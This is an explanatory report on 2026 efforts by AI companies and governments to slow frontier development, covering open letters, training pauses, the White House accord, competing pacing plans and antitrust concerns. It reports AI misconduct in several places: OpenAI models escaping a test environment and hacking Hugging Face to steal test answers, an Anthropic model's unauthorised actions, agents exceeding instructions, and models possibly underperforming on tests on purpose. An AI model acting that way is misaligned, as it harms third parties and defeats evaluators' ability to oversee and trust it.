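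Scher and Thiergart use computation as a stand-in for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. Governments could instead test models directly, and inspectors may soon be able to confirm that the model a company submits for testing is the one it uses. But existing tests cannot establish many of the properties that matter, and a model might deliberately do badly on them.

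Negotiators could reduce disputes over test results by agreeing in advance on the tests, the scores that would trigger a halt and who decides unclear cases. Each government would then have to accept that the procedure might stop a project it considered safe. A fixed limit on computation would cause fewer disputes at first, but the governments would have to keep agreeing on how far to lower it.

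## Have AI companies and governments begun to slow development together?

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI training, and neither have the companies closest to the frontier. But in 2026 the heads of several of those companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, delayed some of their own work. A public call for a slowdown is weak evidence that a company is willing to slow down, because the company gives up almost nothing by making it. A promise is stronger evidence, provided outsiders can tell when the company breaks it. A delay is stronger still, but only if the company wouldn't have delayed anyway.

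### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,200 people soon signed. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing the automation of AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of 28 July were anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing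 the Frontier* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It therefore looks more like an industry position than a revolt by worried staff, which may be why it makes no commitments.

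The vague wording also made it easy for people to sign without agreeing on what should follow. By the end of November, Amodei wanted Congress to pass a law, while OpenAI, whose chief scientist had also signed, was proposing standards that the companies would share.

The statement came soon after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. One was this incident, and the other was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

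Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with China. He committed Anthropic only to the first step.

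Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised evaluators at OpenAI as well. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, replied, "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Access for evaluators is the clearest case so far of one company's promise spreading to another. Anthropic has since let researchers from METR review its internal data and interview its staff. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Arms inspectors face the same problem. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but without them or something similar, no company could know whether its rivals had slowed down.

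### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI was the first to announce a pause in training. In August it said it had stopped *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this stage, a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that the Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. The new security work was expensive and delayed research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing costs of the work it covered.

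PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Astra training did fall sharply that month, but OpenAI increased its work on other models, which offset most of the fall.

Anthropic then disclosed its own pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

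In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after disclosing more cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

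All these pauses followed incidents at the company that paused. A company whose agents have broken into other people's systems has good reasons to stop and fix the problem, whatever its rivals are doing. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that the companies were slowing down together, though they do show that frontier companies can stop expensive work at short notice.

### The White House accord

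On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. It also promised to work with an outside auditor and to make an independent committee of its board responsible for the whole system, but none of these promises concerns the speed of development.

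Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or testing method, so audits could differ greatly between companies. Some signatories were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to, as NEPM reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

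The six companies met administration officials again on 3 December and accepted some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet.

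These dates make the accord easier to check than the earlier statements. In February, anyone can ask the companies who their auditors are and whether the committees have met. The accord could slow development indirectly if an auditor found a problem serious enough for a board to hold a model back. But a company could meet every deadline and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

### Two plans on one day

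On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published a plan that addresses the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to prohibit training or releasing models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He also proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, with a regulator able to extend the wait.

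Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which does not apply to safety research. In an example with invented figures, a company trains a new model every 90 days, and each new model speeds up its research further. The table shows how much less research the company completes in a 90-day cycle with waits of different lengths than it would with no wait.

| Length of wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
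|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% less | 8% less |
| 60 days | 11% less | 33% less |
| 90 days | 17% less | 50% less |

By design, the wait has more effect when AI is improving itself faster. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But a 14-day wait has little effect even if each model doubles the speed of research. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

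Anthropic has also postponed its next frontier model's *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. The start has moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay.

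Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

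OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gave to the word that came next

A model that gives the correct word a 25% chance on average, using the geometric mean over the whole text, has a perplexity of 4. At 50%, the perplexity is 2, so a lower figure means a better model. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, even though competitors could learn from them.

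Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. If one company tested its model on computer code and another used novels, the first would probably get a lower perplexity even if the models were equally good, because code is more predictable. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

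The two plans differ most over who would be in charge. Amodei wants public agencies, or testers they license, to be able to stop a model. OpenAI wants standards that all the companies follow, but as Diario TI notes, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them. Still, OpenAI has a fair complaint about the present situation. Altman and Brockman write that their September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that they increasingly make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

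### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact to train fewer or smaller models could look like one. Six days after Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

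Amodei had warned that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which it has not granted so far. Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, from November, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

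The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree on. Comparing methods for testing models is much easier to defend than setting a joint date before which nobody may start a training run. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that the signatories promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" for safety. That promise does not give them permission to slow development together.

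Antitrust law is therefore a bigger problem for OpenAI's plan than for Amodei's. Companies that obey a law requiring a 60-day wait don't have to agree with one another on anything. But passing that law could take longer than negotiating a private standard. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow.

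### Would the rules shut out rivals?

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed with Sacks and thought Clark and Amodei meant what they said.

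The timing of Anthropic's announcements has added to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it called for a slowdown in June. Amodei's November essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that investors didn't see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

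A rule can protect large companies even if its supporters care about safety, so it makes more sense to ask which companies each part of Amodei's plan would burden than whether he is sincere. Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar national rule would restrict the leading companies most and hardly affect a start-up. But much of the cost of audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators is probably the same for a small company as for a large one. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes this objection in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), arguing that regulation for companies with armies of lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep others out.

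Two of Amodei's positions count against the charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably take the opposite positions. Still, any slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leading companies.

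Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could shut it down. That problem would remain even if the rules were fair to start-ups.

### What governments have done

The US government has delayed frontier models more directly than any joint effort by the companies has. In the summer it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. It also made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, as Nolan reports. The government acted alone, with few published rules, and restricted access to finished models rather than the training of new ones.

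American officials have been much less willing to slow development itself, mainly because, like Vice-President Vance, they doubt that China would do the same. Amodei partly agrees, since he insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he puts the American lead over Chinese models at up to 6 to 12 months. If every American company delayed its work by six weeks and China did not, they would lose 12% to 23% of a lead that size, which is a real loss but a bearable one if it happens only once.

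Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft. These measures might make Washington more willing to slow down, but they could make Beijing less willing. China's leaders would be discussing restraint with a government that was trying to hold them back, and they might suspect that the agreement had the same purpose.

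In September, Finland and Norway led a group of countries in a call for coordinated pacing. Neither the United States nor China had joined at the launch, though the list of signatories has changed since then. All other countries together have only about a tenth of the world's compute. The signatories could therefore affect frontier training only if they persuaded one of the two powers, or if some of them used their leverage over the supply of chips.

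The United States and China also agreed that month, during a Chinese state visit, to a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline could help in an emergency, for example if an AI agent from one country escaped and attacked computers in the other. But it doesn't limit what either side may train, and the dialogue has no means of verification.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei praised the White House's work with China but mentioned only the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. He would very likely have mentioned an agreement to limit training, since his own third step is meant to lead to one.

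### How much has development slowed?

The table lists the main delays since June and judges whether each would probably have happened without any joint effort to slow down.

| Delay | Length | Reason given | Likely without a joint effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | US export controls | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning at OpenAI | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Yes |
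| Training of unreleased Anthropic models | Several weeks | Two incidents in July | Yes |
| OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Agents exceeding their instructions | Probably |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | Probably |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Unclear |

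The last delay is the best candidate for deliberate pacing, because Anthropic wasn't responding to an incident, but it is hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pre-training by more than a month to protect the model from theft. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the start date very probably did move. But outsiders can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic chose for safety and how much it would have needed anyway, for example because chips arrived late.

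Even if all six weeks are real, the delay is short compared with the pace of AI development. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and six weeks is about 15% of that time. If the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that.

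The delay looks even smaller because AI is contributing more to research. According to WPXI, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks a year would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Those small gaps show how much Anthropic is risking, but they also limit how much its delay can slow the frontier as a whole. If Anthropic leads by one month and waits six weeks, the next company reaches the same point after one month, so the delay sets the frontier back by only a month. If Anthropic isn't in the lead, the delay may not slow the frontier at all.

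The other leading companies don't seem to have matched it so far. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's statement of 30 November included no new delay. Earlier that month, the testing company Artificial Analysis had ranked one of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

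Anthropic kept releasing models too. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But customers wouldn't have noticed the pre-training delay yet, because it affects models that would come out in 2027.

Anthropic's postponement has therefore probably set the frontier back by zero to six weeks. OpenAI's pauses may have added a little to the delay, especially if its largest reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for long. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost a large part of its several-month lead as a result. That delay was longer than any of the later ones, and it began months before anyone signed *Pacing the Frontier*.
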